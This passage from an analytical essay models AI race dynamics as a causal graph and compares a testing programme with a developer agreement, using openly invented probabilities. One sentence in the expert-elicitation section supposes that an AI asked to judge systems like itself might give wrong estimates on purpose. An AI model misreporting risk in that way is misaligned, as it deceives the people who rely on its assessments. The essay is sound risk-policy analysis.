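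"Race dynamics" is too vague to be a node in a causal graph until someone says how to measure it. One option is to ask managers, on fixed dates, when they expect a rival to release a comparable model. Competitive pressure counts as high if they expect one within three months and low otherwise. This measures managers' beliefs because people who fear a rival hurry whether or not the rival exists, as some structural biologists probably did.

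The measure must also leave out the effects of pressure. If an analyst called pressure "high" whenever a company cut its tests, the arrow from pressure to testing would be true by definition. The MIT repository's definition of competitive dynamics has this problem because it includes the greater risk of unsafe releases.

Three months is an arbitrary cut-off, and the measure ignores how much a company would lose by coming second. In the game theory models, that loss matters as much as how close the race is. An analyst with enough data could add that loss as another factor. Managers might also exaggerate their rivals' progress to excuse a decision, so internal forecasts from before the decision would be better evidence than interviews afterwards.

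### From pressure to hazards

The next step is to add mediators, each with a measure of its own.

| Mediator | Possible measure | Likely effect of pressure | What it affects next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing time | Weeks spent testing the version released | Shorter | Misaligned releases and misuse |
| Security spending | Share of the budget for protecting models | Lower, or higher if the company fears spies | Theft of models |
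| Disclosure | Days from release to the safety report | Later | How soon outsiders find faults |
| Political influence | Lobbying records and comments on draft laws | More opposition to costly rules | Testing and security at every developer |

The evidence for these effects is uneven. OpenAI's testers blamed competitive pressure for their shorter schedule, but nobody has shown that this pressure caused a particular lapse in security. Besides lobbying for weaker rules, big companies in a race may set their own standards that everybody else ends up following, according to one expert surveyed by Saeri and colleagues. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the danger of losing ground to competitors. If these critics succeed, weaker rules will also affect developers that were under little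 competitive pressure themselves.

The main paths now look like this:

- competitive pressure → shorter testing → release of a misaligned system
- competitive pressure → shorter testing → misuse of a released model
- competitive pressure → weaker security → theft of a model → misuse of the stolen copy
- competitive pressure → later disclosure → longer use of a faulty system
- competitive pressure → lobbying → weaker rules → shorter testing and weaker security

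One hazard in the graph can lead to another, as when a model is stolen and then misused. An assessor should count the damage done with a stolen model once, under misuse, and count only the developer's own losses under theft.

The list is certainly incomplete. Barrett and Baum put a box marked "other" in many branches of their tree, and a graph of race dynamics similarly needs an arrow from pressure straight to each hazard for the routes that nobody has listed. Without it, a law that protected all four mediators would appear to make racing harmless. Racing would still be hazardous if developers found new ways to save time, as fundamental cause theory would predict.

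Pressure can also weaken a safeguard without shortening or removing it. A test prevents a dangerous release only if managers act on the result. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI*, call the capacity to hold back "capability restraint", a term they take from Joe Carlsmith, and argue that evaluating risks is worth much less without it. Suppose tests detect 80% of dangerous models and managers hold back 90% of those, so that together they stop 72%. If pressure leaves the tests unchanged but leads managers to hold back only half of the detected models, they stop 40%, and a law guaranteeing twelve weeks of testing wouldn't fix this.

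In this example, pressure is an effect modifier. The analyst draws one arrow from testing to the release and another from pressure to the release, then estimates a probability for each combination of the two. The drawing looks the same whether or not pressure weakens the effect of testing, so readers have to check the probabilities or rely on a note the analyst writes on the arrow.

### Asking for the probabilities

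Experts can now estimate how likely each hazard would be if somebody set pressure high or low. The difference between the two estimates is the total effect of pressure on that hazard.

An expert who is asked a question that begins "if pressure is low" may imagine a world where AI has stalled and nobody has anything to race for, which would be safer for other reasons. The question should say what lowers the pressure, such as an agreement on release dates, and that AI starts out equally capable in the low-pressure and high-pressure cases.

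The broad probability bands that Wisakanto and colleagues use are sensible for rare events but could hide the effect of pressure here. An expert might put the chance of theft between 1% and 10% under both high and low pressure, and still believe that high pressure triples it. It would be better to ask experts how many times more likely high pressure makes the theft.

It's also hard to know whom to ask for estimates. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed such problems. People who understand both AI and a field such as biological weapons are rare. Good general forecasters might partly replace them, though perhaps not on very technical questions. AI models can simulate experts cheaply, and some research has found that their estimates correlate well with people's. But an AI would be judging the danger of systems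 like itself, and a capable one might have reasons to give wrong estimates.

Each yes-or-no cause added to a hazard doubles the number of probabilities to estimate, so five causes require 32. Ten uncertain quantities have 45 pairs that might be correlated, and Jackson and colleagues say that most current models assume they aren't. Many at the workshop doubted that the available data justified more complicated models. The graph should therefore include only what the decision requires. To estimate only the total effect of pressure, an analyst needs two probabilities for each hazard and no mediators. The analyst needs mediators to compare reducing pressure with protecting tests or guarding models.

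### Progress as a confounder and a result

Fast technical progress is the hardest factor to place in the graph. It can be a confounder that makes the race look more harmful than it is, as in the earlier example of capability jumps.

Like a race, progress in AI capabilities is a common cause of several hazards. Jackson and colleagues point out that abilities tend to improve together. A model that is good at writing malware, for example, is probably also good at evading detection. Several hazards increasing in the same year would therefore be weak evidence for the influence of competition. Grey and Segerie write that amplifiers such as racing operate independently of any specific AI capability. That is reasonable if it means that a race can worsen many kinds of hazard, but how hard companies race surely depends on what AI can do.

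Controlling for progress would deal with the confounding, but racing also speeds progress up, so progress is a mediator too and controlling for it would hide part of the harm. Adding dates solves the problem for a single year:

- capability in January → pressure during the year → capability in December → hazards in the following year
- capability in January → hazards during the year

An analyst estimating the effect of pressure in March should control for capability in January, which the pressure can't have changed, but not for capability in December, which is partly a result of it. In a race that lasts several years, each December's capability is both a result of past pressure and a cause of future pressure, so the analyst has to work forward one year at a time, letting capability respond to pressure each year.

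Adding dates to the graph also lets it show feedback, such as a theft that helps a rival catch up and so increases the pressure to race the next year. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe in *Against racing to AGI* that experts generally put AI companies' security at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, where only level 5 would stop a determined attack by a powerful state. Feedback might also reduce the pressure, for example if governments respond to a frightening incident with common rules.

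Kasirzadeh argues that small AI-related disruptions could gradually weaken institutions until a shock they would once have survived causes a collapse. To represent this gradual damage, the graph would need a separate box for society's resilience in each year, with an arrow from each box to the next.

Some arrows may change sign from one stage of the race to another. In the model from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, verifying AGI research slows the race during development but makes the final stage less stable, so an analyst who assigned verification one fixed effect would be wrong about at least one stage.

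Drawing a separate box for each factor in each year makes the graph large, with 40 boxes for eight factors over five years. Jackson and colleagues mention two alternatives, which are to keep the graph static and redraw it often, or to simulate the actors and let them react to one another. I expect a static graph to work well enough for next year's budget, but a treaty meant to last a decade would depend heavily on feedback.

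### Only one world to observe

Nobody can check a model of AI catastrophe against past cases, the way insurers check flood models against flood records, because no AI catastrophe has happened. Jackson and colleagues add that good records of near misses are also scarce. It is also impossible to observe how the same companies would have developed AI without rivals.

Researchers can still test some of the arrows separately. Records from embedded evaluators would help them check the arrow from pressure to testing. To check the next arrow, a developer could test one model for twelve weeks and record which dangerous faults appeared only after the fifth week. This would show how much a five-week test misses, whatever the reason for stopping early. Researchers have no such test for the last steps, from a bad release to a catastrophe.

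The graph's structure is uncertain, as well as its probabilities. Barrett and Baum didn't know whether one successful safety measure would be enough to make an AI's goals safe or whether every measure had to work, so they labelled two of their gates "AND/OR?". With two measures that each fail independently 10% of the time, the chance of unsafe goals is 1% if one working measure is enough and 19% if both must work. An analyst who doesn't know which case applies should calculate both.

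The workshop participants largely agreed on using several models rather than looking for the best one. Two models might give very different estimates of expected damage but both show that policy A prevents more of it than policy B, which may be enough to choose between the policies. Such agreement is only reassuring if the models differ in the assumptions that affect the comparison. If they all leave out competition, for example, none of them will show any benefit from reducing it.

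### What lies above the race

Competitive pressure also has causes, including expected profit, especially if the first to reach key capabilities takes a disproportionate share of the rewards, as Grey and Segerie expect. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that well-designed liability rules could discourage unsafe deployment, which suggests that such rules could reduce the profit a developer expects from winning recklessly.

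Rivalry between states is another cause. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they saw the alternative, falling behind a rival, as unacceptable. A government can sometimes stop companies from lowering safety standards to compete with one another, but no government has the same authority over other states.

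People may also race because they believe that others are racing. In 2018, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that talk of an AI race carried risks separate from those of an actual race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a 2025 paper in which Ó hÉigeartaigh found that neither public rhetoric nor investment evidence showed that China was pursuing a race to AGI. They conclude that American efforts to win could be a self-fulfilling prophecy.

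*Against racing to AGI* also argued in 2025 that no race to AGI was yet under way, because governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers moved freely between laboratories, and developers published many leading models. This is harder to accept for companies now that several of them have cited rivals to explain decisions they made in 2026. But the paper defines racing strictly, as behaviour driven mainly by the goal of getting AGI first, and a company can be under strong competitive pressure without meeting that definition.

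Every cause on the graph has causes of its own, so there is no natural place to stop tracing them upstream. Expected profits depend on investors, whose expectations depend on earlier technology booms, and distrust between America and China has a long history.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a preliminary working paper, offers one way to look for a stopping point. It lists five conditions for a trap of this kind: several independent actors, choices that harm others, an incentive to defect whatever others do, a better outcome for everyone if all cooperate, and obstacles to enforcement. If each condition is necessary, removing one would end the trap. Dasdan doubts that standard solutions can do this for AI, but liability law and inspections at least try to change the incentive to defect and the obstacles to enforcement.

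For practical purposes, an analyst tracing causes upstream can stop at a factor that some actor can change. A company's board can change its release dates, a legislature can change who pays for an accident, and two presidents can agree on inspections, so each needs a graph that starts from a different factor. Confounders such as unexpected technical progress still belong on the graph even if nobody can change them, because leaving them out would distort the other estimates.

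### Arrows of opposite sign

Racing could also reduce some risks. *Against racing to AGI* presents the case for this before rejecting it. If a careful developer or a democratic state holds back, a less careful or authoritarian rival may build AGI first and use it to dominate everyone else. Safety researchers may also need the most advanced models, to study and to use as assistants. Barrett and Baum cite the possibility that a self-improving AI built earlier, on weaker hardware, would improve more slowly and so be easier to contain. They add that building it earlier would also leave less time to design it safely.

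A graph can show both sides if each arrow has a sign. A plus means more of one factor leads to more of the next, and a minus means it leads to less. Multiplying the signs along a path shows whether its overall effect is positive or negative.

| Path from one actor's speed to harm | Signs | Effect of more speed |
|---|---|---|
| Speed → chance that the careful actor leads → harm by a careless leader | + − | Less harm |
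| Speed → access to advanced models for safety research → misaligned release | + − | Less harm |
| Speed → time for testing and safety research → misaligned release | − − | More harm |
| Speed → time for laws and diplomacy → misuse or war | − − | More harm |
| Speed → rivals' speed → careless release by a rival | + + | More harm |

The signs don't show which path is strongest, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss most of them. A lead might not allow anyone to dominate, because a rival only slightly behind could steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centres. Even if the leader's AI were well aligned, preventive war and the gradual transfer of power from people to machines would still be dangers. Laws and diplomacy could help with those, but they are slow, and a better model wouldn't speed them up much.

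For safety research, they suppose that racing doubles the speed of AI development. Each generation of models is then current for half as long, so researchers have half as much time to learn from it before a more dangerous one arrives. This reply is strong if the whole field speeds up, but much weaker as advice to one company among several, because researchers gain little time if only that company slows down.

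Much therefore depends on how rivals respond. The case for racing treats the choice as a prisoner's dilemma, and *Against racing to AGI* revises the payoffs to one country as follows.

| | Case for racing | After the revision |
|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 |

In the original version, a country does better to race whatever its rival does. After the revision, a country gains nothing by racing alone, but it still does better to race if its rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. They think such certainty is unrealistic, because restraint by one side makes the other less likely to race.

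The table shows how large that influence would have to be, if we take the numbers literally (the paper intends only their order). Suppose the rival races with probability $r$ if the country races and $q$ if it holds back. With the revised payoffs, racing is worth $3-2r$ and holding back is worth $3-3q$, so holding back is better when

$$q < \tfrac{2}{3}r$$

Restraint has to reduce the rival's chance of racing by more than a third, for example from 90% to below 60%. With the original payoffs, that chance would have to fall below about 27%.

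There is hardly any evidence on how strongly states respond to restraint. In the £2 race, the odds that a volunteer chose Unsafe were at most about 1.8 times as high after a rival had done so. An effect of that size would lower a 90% probability only to about 83%. Restraint alone would probably not be enough, so the case against racing depends on governments using tools the volunteers lacked, such as inspections, sanctions and offers to share benefits.

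Most of the case for racing is a case against one developer slowing down alone. If an agreement reduced the pressure on all the leading developers, careless ones would slow down too, and careful ones would have less need to stay ahead. The danger of a careless developer leading would return if anyone cheated or stayed outside the agreement. The graph therefore needs separate nodes for one developer's speed and the pressure on all of them, because intervening on one node can have the opposite effect to intervening on the other.

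## How priorities change: a worked example

A causal graph shows which harms an intervention could prevent, but anyone with a limited budget also needs to know how many it is likely to prevent. Nobody has reliable figures for racing, so the numbers in this example are invented. They cover a single period, such as the next five years, in which the pressure on all the leading developers is either intense (probability 0.7) or eased (probability 0.3). The four hazards are a misaligned release, the theft of a model, an accident in AI-controlled infrastructure, and someone using AI to seize power. They are equally harmful and, at a given level of pressure, independent of one another.

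| Hazard | Intense pressure | Eased pressure | Average | Share due to intense pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned release | 10% | 4% | 8.2% | 51% |
| Model theft | 8% | 4% | 6.8% | 41% |
| Infrastructure accident | 6% | 2% | 4.8% | 58% |
| Seizure of power | 5% | 4% | 4.7% | 15% |
| Expected number of disasters | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.245 | 43% |

The first two columns give the probabilities if somebody set the pressure from outside, so the example assumes that the arrows from pressure to the hazards are real. Each average weights those two figures by how likely each level of pressure is. For a misaligned release, it is

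$$0.7 \times 10\% + 0.3 \times 4\% = 8.2\%$$

The four averages add up to 0.245 expected disasters. If pressure were certain to be eased, the total would be 0.14. The difference of 0.105 is 43% of the original total, which is the attributable fraction for intense pressure. The largest single hazard, misaligned release, accounts for 33% of the original total, so a list that ranked pressure alongside the hazards would put pressure first.

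### Two programmes for the same money

Suppose a government can afford only one of two programmes. Better testing would halve the chance of a misaligned release, however intense the competitive pressure. An agreement between developers would cut the chance of intense pressure from 70% to 50%.

Testing prevents half of 0.082, or 0.041 expected disasters. The agreement moves 20 points of probability from a world with 0.29 expected disasters to one with 0.14, so it prevents

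$$0.2 \times (0.29 - 0.14) = 0.030$$

Testing reduces risk more than the agreement does, even though testing acts on only one hazard and the agreement acts on all four. To match testing, the agreement would have to cut the chance of intense pressure by $0.041/0.15$, or about 27 percentage points, from 70% to 43%.

The agreement would look even worse to an analyst who considered only one hazard. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) defines *bottleneck analysis* as looking for the stage of a causal chain where an intervention would most disrupt the whole process. On the chain that leads to a misaligned release, the agreement prevents only 0.012 disasters. It prevents another 0.018 on the other three chains, so a fair comparison has to cover the whole graph.

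A government that funded both programmes would prevent 0.065 disasters, slightly less than the 0.071 obtained by adding their separate effects, because testing alone would stop half of the misaligned releases that the agreement prevents.

### If pressure weakens the tests

So far, testing has worked equally well at both levels of pressure. But a hurried company may run the tests badly or ignore the results, as with the layers of safeguards that all weaken together. Suppose testing removes only 20% of misaligned releases under intense pressure and 50% under eased pressure. It then prevents

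$$0.7 \times 0.10 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.04 \times 0.5 = 0.020$$

The agreement still prevents 0.030 and is now the better programme. It would match testing with a cut of only 13 points.

The ranking therefore depends on how well testing works in a race. With these numbers, testing is better if it removes more than about 34% of misaligned releases under intense pressure. A trial that recorded which faults a rushed test missed would help measure that.

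Easing the pressure does not change the value of the weaker tests in this example. They remove 20% of a 10% risk under intense pressure and 50% of a 4% risk under eased pressure, which is two percentage points either way. Tests that remove half the risk at either level of pressure are more useful under intense pressure, because there is more risk to remove.

### Two disasters at once

The chance of two or more of these disasters is 2.8% under intense pressure and 0.7% under eased pressure, or 2.2% on average. An analyst who ignored the common cause and treated the four average probabilities as independent would get 2.0%.

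The two figures are close because pressure is usually intense and does not change the chance of each hazard very much. Rarer but more powerful pressure would widen the gap. Suppose pressure is intense only 10% of the time, and each hazard has a 2% chance the rest of the time. Keeping the same averages would require a 64% chance of a misaligned release under intense pressure, and chances between 29% and 50% for the other hazards. The chance of two or more disasters would then be 6.1%, three times what it would be if they were independent.

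Coincidence would also matter more if two disasters together did more than twice the harm of one, but that wouldn't necessarily favour the agreement. In the original example, reliable testing would still be the better choice however heavily the government weighted coincidences. The agreement lowers the chance of two or more disasters from 2.2% to 1.7%, while testing lowers it to 1.5%, because misaligned release is the most likely hazard and therefore the most likely to be one of the two.

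### Changing the assumptions

The next table shows how the comparison changes with the severity of the harms and a possible benefit of racing. An ordinary disaster counts as 1 unit of harm.

| Version of the example | Share due to intense pressure | Agreement prevents | Testing prevents | Cut needed to match testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 43% | 0.030 | 0.041 | 27 points |
| Tests weaken under pressure | 43% | 0.030 | 0.020 | 13 points |
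| Seizure of power is ten times as bad | 25% | 0.048 | 0.041 | 17 points |
| Misaligned release is ten times as bad | 49% | 0.138 | 0.410 | 59 points |
| Easing pressure raises seizure of power to 8% | 30% | 0.022 | 0.041 | 37 points |

A seizure of power might be worse than the other disasters because it could be permanent. If it is ten times as bad, the single percentage point that racing adds to its probability counts as ten, and the agreement prevents more harm than testing. The government should then also consider a third option, a programme that halves the chance of a seizure of power. This would prevent 0.235 units of harm, almost five times as much as the agreement.

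Racing might also protect against a seizure of power, perhaps because rivals keep one another in check. In the last row of the table, easing the pressure raises the probability of a seizure from 5% to 8%, and the agreement loses about a quarter of its value. If all the harms are equally bad, that probability would have to reach 19% before the agreement did more harm than good. If a seizure of power is ten times as bad as the others, it would have to reach only 6.4%. Someone who fears tyranny far more than accidents could therefore reasonably oppose an agreement that someone else considers clearly beneficial, even if they agree on every other number.

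Another possible benefit of racing is that it could get humanity through a dangerous period sooner. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, mentions work by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell suggesting that faster growth may be worthwhile if it does this. In the example, intense pressure roughly doubles the number of disasters, from 0.14 to 0.29, so easing it would lead to more disasters in total if it made the dangerous period more than about twice as long. The argument holds only if the danger eventually ends and a hurried world is able to end it.

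### How hard is the race to change?

Equal cost is probably the least realistic assumption in the example, though it is the most convenient. The agreement would prevent more harm per pound than testing if it cost less than 73% as much. If it cost twice as much, testing would prevent far more harm per pound.

The agreement might also end intense pressure altogether if everyone joined, but fail completely otherwise. It would then need a 39% chance of success to match reliable testing, or 19% to match the weaker tests. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes a treaty, holds that halting the race would take coordination among "all relevant companies and governments". If five parties each had an independent 80% chance of joining, all five would join 33% of the time, which is enough to match the weaker tests but not reliable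 testing. Governments watch one another, though, so their decisions wouldn't be independent, and the chance could be higher if the first signatures encouraged the rest.

Jones gives a general formula in which tractability counts as much as the size of a risk. The best ratio of spending on safety to spending on consumption is the product of three things: how strongly the risk responds to spending, how large the risk is, and how much people value the rest of their lives. Jones's rough minimum values are as follows.

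$$0.01 \times 1\% \times 180 = 1.8\%$$

The first number means that 1% more spending reduces the risk by 0.01% of its size, and the last values an average American's remaining life at 180 years of consumption. Because the three numbers multiply, a risk twice as large but half as responsive to spending deserves the same budget. Jones applies this to AI risk as a whole, but the same reasoning explains the result above. Intense pressure is responsible for more harm (0.105) than misaligned releases (0.082), but the agreement removes only two-sevenths of the harm from pressure, while testing removes half of the harm from misaligned releases.

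### The share of blame and the value of acting

The share attributable to pressure is a poor guide to which programme to choose. In the table of variations, the agreement does worst against testing in the row where that share is highest (49%), and beats testing in the row where it is lowest (25%).

Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, argues that we can't use a population attributable fraction to work out how much disease is preventable until we name an intervention. For obesity, persuading people to eat better and exercise would affect mortality quite differently from removing the same fat by liposuction, yet the attributable fraction is a single number. The effects of easing a race by treaty and easing it by letting one company buy all the others could differ at least as much.

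The fraction also grows when analysts define the cause more broadly. Levine points out that being over 15 "causes" 100% of breast cancer in this sense. In the worked example, suppose the 30% chance of eased pressure consists of a 20% chance of moderate pressure, with 0.17 expected disasters, and a 10% chance of slight pressure, with 0.08. The average for eased pressure is still 0.14. If the analyst counts moderate pressure as intense, the share attributable to intense pressure rises from 43% to 67%, even though the underlying risks are the same.

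Epidemiologists have a better measure for this purpose, the impact fraction. *Pathway-specific population attributable fractions* describes it as the reduction in disease from a realistic intervention, such as a tobacco tax that makes people smoke 5% fewer cigarettes. In the original example, the impact fraction is 12% for the agreement and 17% for testing. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that avoidable burden, the harm that changes from now on could prevent, is arguably more useful for setting priorities than attributable burden. They have mostly estimated attributable burden because it is easier and because they expect the two to be closely correlated. That correlation may hold for blood pressure and smoking, but it doesn't hold for the five rows in the table. *Disease proportions attributable to environment* warns that people easily misuse attributable shares to rank preventable causes.

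Reactor engineers face a similar problem when they score the importance of each component. *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications* (Vesely, Davis and colleagues, 1983) defines two such scores. Risk reduction worth helps engineers decide what to improve. For pressure, it is the present risk divided by the risk if pressure were eased, $0.245/0.14 = 1.75$. Risk achievement worth helps them decide what to keep in good order. For pressure, it is the risk if pressure were certain to be intense, divided by the present risk, or 1.18. Easing the race would lower the risk more than letting it get worse would raise it, because the race is probably intense already.

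But the first score contains the same information as the attributable share. A formula from Laitonen and Niemelä (2014), in *Analyzing system changes with importance measure pairs*, converts one into the other:

$$\frac{1}{1 - 0.43} \approx 1.75$$

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which advises the American nuclear regulator, has recommended comparing how the actual options affect the risk of an accident wherever possible. It added in *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000) that several components can each be unimportant yet matter as a group. Four safeguards that each removed 15% of one hazard would separately prevent between 0.007 and 0.012 disasters. Together they would prevent 0.037, more than the agreement would, so a government that compared the agreement with one safeguard at a time could easily miss the better package.

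### What control and knowledge are worth

Decision analysts can value a change to a factor in a causal model before anyone has designed a programme to bring it about. Shachter and Heckerman (2010), in *Pearl Causality and the Value of Control*, define the value of control as the most a decision-maker should pay a "hypothetical wizard" to set the probabilities of an uncertain factor as favourably as possible. The value of do is the most one should pay to force the factor to its single best value. They prove that the two are equal for a factor with no causes of its own in the model, such as pressure in this example. Here both equal 0.105 disasters, the most that any programme could prevent by acting on pressure alone.

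The two values can differ for other factors. A shop gains nothing by forcing its sales forecast to always read "highest demand", but it gains a lot by making the forecast more accurate. Control includes the second kind of change. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) calls this a soft intervention because it changes the factor's probabilities without forcing one outcome. The agreement is also a soft intervention, since it makes eased pressure more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

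Real interventions may also have side effects. Shachter and Heckerman cite the story of the monkey's paw, in which a man wishes for money and receives it through the death of his son. Suppose the government eased the pressure by letting developers merge, but the mergers also made it easier to seize power. If they raised the probability of a seizure of power by three percentage points at either level of pressure, they would cancel the whole benefit of cutting the chance of intense pressure to 50%. *Describing and Valuing Interventions That Observe or Control Decision Situations* calls the absence of such side effects "purity" and how well an intervention works "quality", and estimates the value of both ideal and imperfect interventions.

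The same framework can be used to value information. In the original example, a reliable prediction of whether pressure will be intense would be worth nothing, because it couldn't change the decision to choose testing. If pressure were going to be intense, the agreement would have a two-in-seven chance of easing it and so prevent 0.043 disasters, but testing would prevent 0.050. If pressure were going to ease anyway, the agreement would achieve nothing, so testing would still be better.

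Knowing whether the tests weaken under pressure would be worth much more. Suppose the government thinks there is an even chance that they do. Testing then prevents 0.0305 disasters on average, barely more than the agreement's 0.030. If the government could find out first, it would choose testing if the tests hold up and the agreement if they weaken, and would prevent 0.0355 disasters on average. *Value of GCR Information* (Barrett, 2017) shows how to turn such a gain into a research budget without putting a price on lives. Research is worth buying as long as the harm prevented per pound, with the cost of the research included, is higher than it would be without the research. Here, the limit is about 16% of the cost of either programme.

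Information that changes people's beliefs doesn't always help them decide. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, interviewed 24 experts and forecasters to find questions whose answers would tell us most about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Eight skilled forecasters then estimated how much each answer would change their minds. Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular questions on forecasting websites. The score measures the expected change in belief, so a dramatic event that almost certainly won't happen counts for little. In the example, a prediction about pressure would score well because it would move the expected number of disasters to either 0.29 or 0.14, but the government would still choose testing in both cases.

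### What an assessment should report

Experts can give the kind of estimates that this calculation needs. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, researchers asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters about the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median specialist put it at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI models reached certain abilities. According to *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, a summary of the results, specialists' forecasts fell close to the original level when they assumed safeguards on the models and mandatory screening of DNA orders. Researchers could ask the same people for forecasts under intense pressure and under eased pressure. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends conditional questions of this sort, because a bare 20% forecast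 gives little information about whether a given action would change it.

Jackson and colleagues recommend recording the evidence for each assumption and how confident the analysts are in it, then revising the model when something important changes, such as the release of a much more capable system. They also warn that many risk models omit so many scenarios that their totals are lower bounds. In this example, omissions would lead the model to undervalue the agreement, because including a missing hazard that racing makes worse would add to the agreement's value but not to that of testing. If racing raised the combined probability of the missing hazards by 5.5 points, the two programmes would be equally good.

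An assessment of any upstream factor could report the following, shown here with the entries for the original example.

| What to report | Entry in the example |
|---|---|
| The factor, its measure and its present level | Pressure on all leading developers, measured by how soon managers expect a rival's release; 70% likely to be intense |
| The comparison level, and what would bring it about | Eased pressure, through an agreement on release dates |
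| The probability of each hazard at both levels | Misaligned release 10% and 4%, and so on |
| The attributable share, with a warning not to add it to the hazards | 43% |
| A specific programme, with its cost and its effect on the factor | The agreement, at the same cost as testing; 70% to 50% |
| The harm it prevents, beside the best downstream alternative | 0.030 against 0.041 |
| The change in the factor needed to match that alternative | 27 points |
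| Side effects, and any harm the factor prevents | None assumed; three more points on seizure of power would cancel the benefit |
| The assumption most likely to reverse the ranking | That tests work equally well under pressure |
| The evidence, its gaps, and what would prompt a revision | Invented numbers and only four hazards; revise after a trial of rushed testing |
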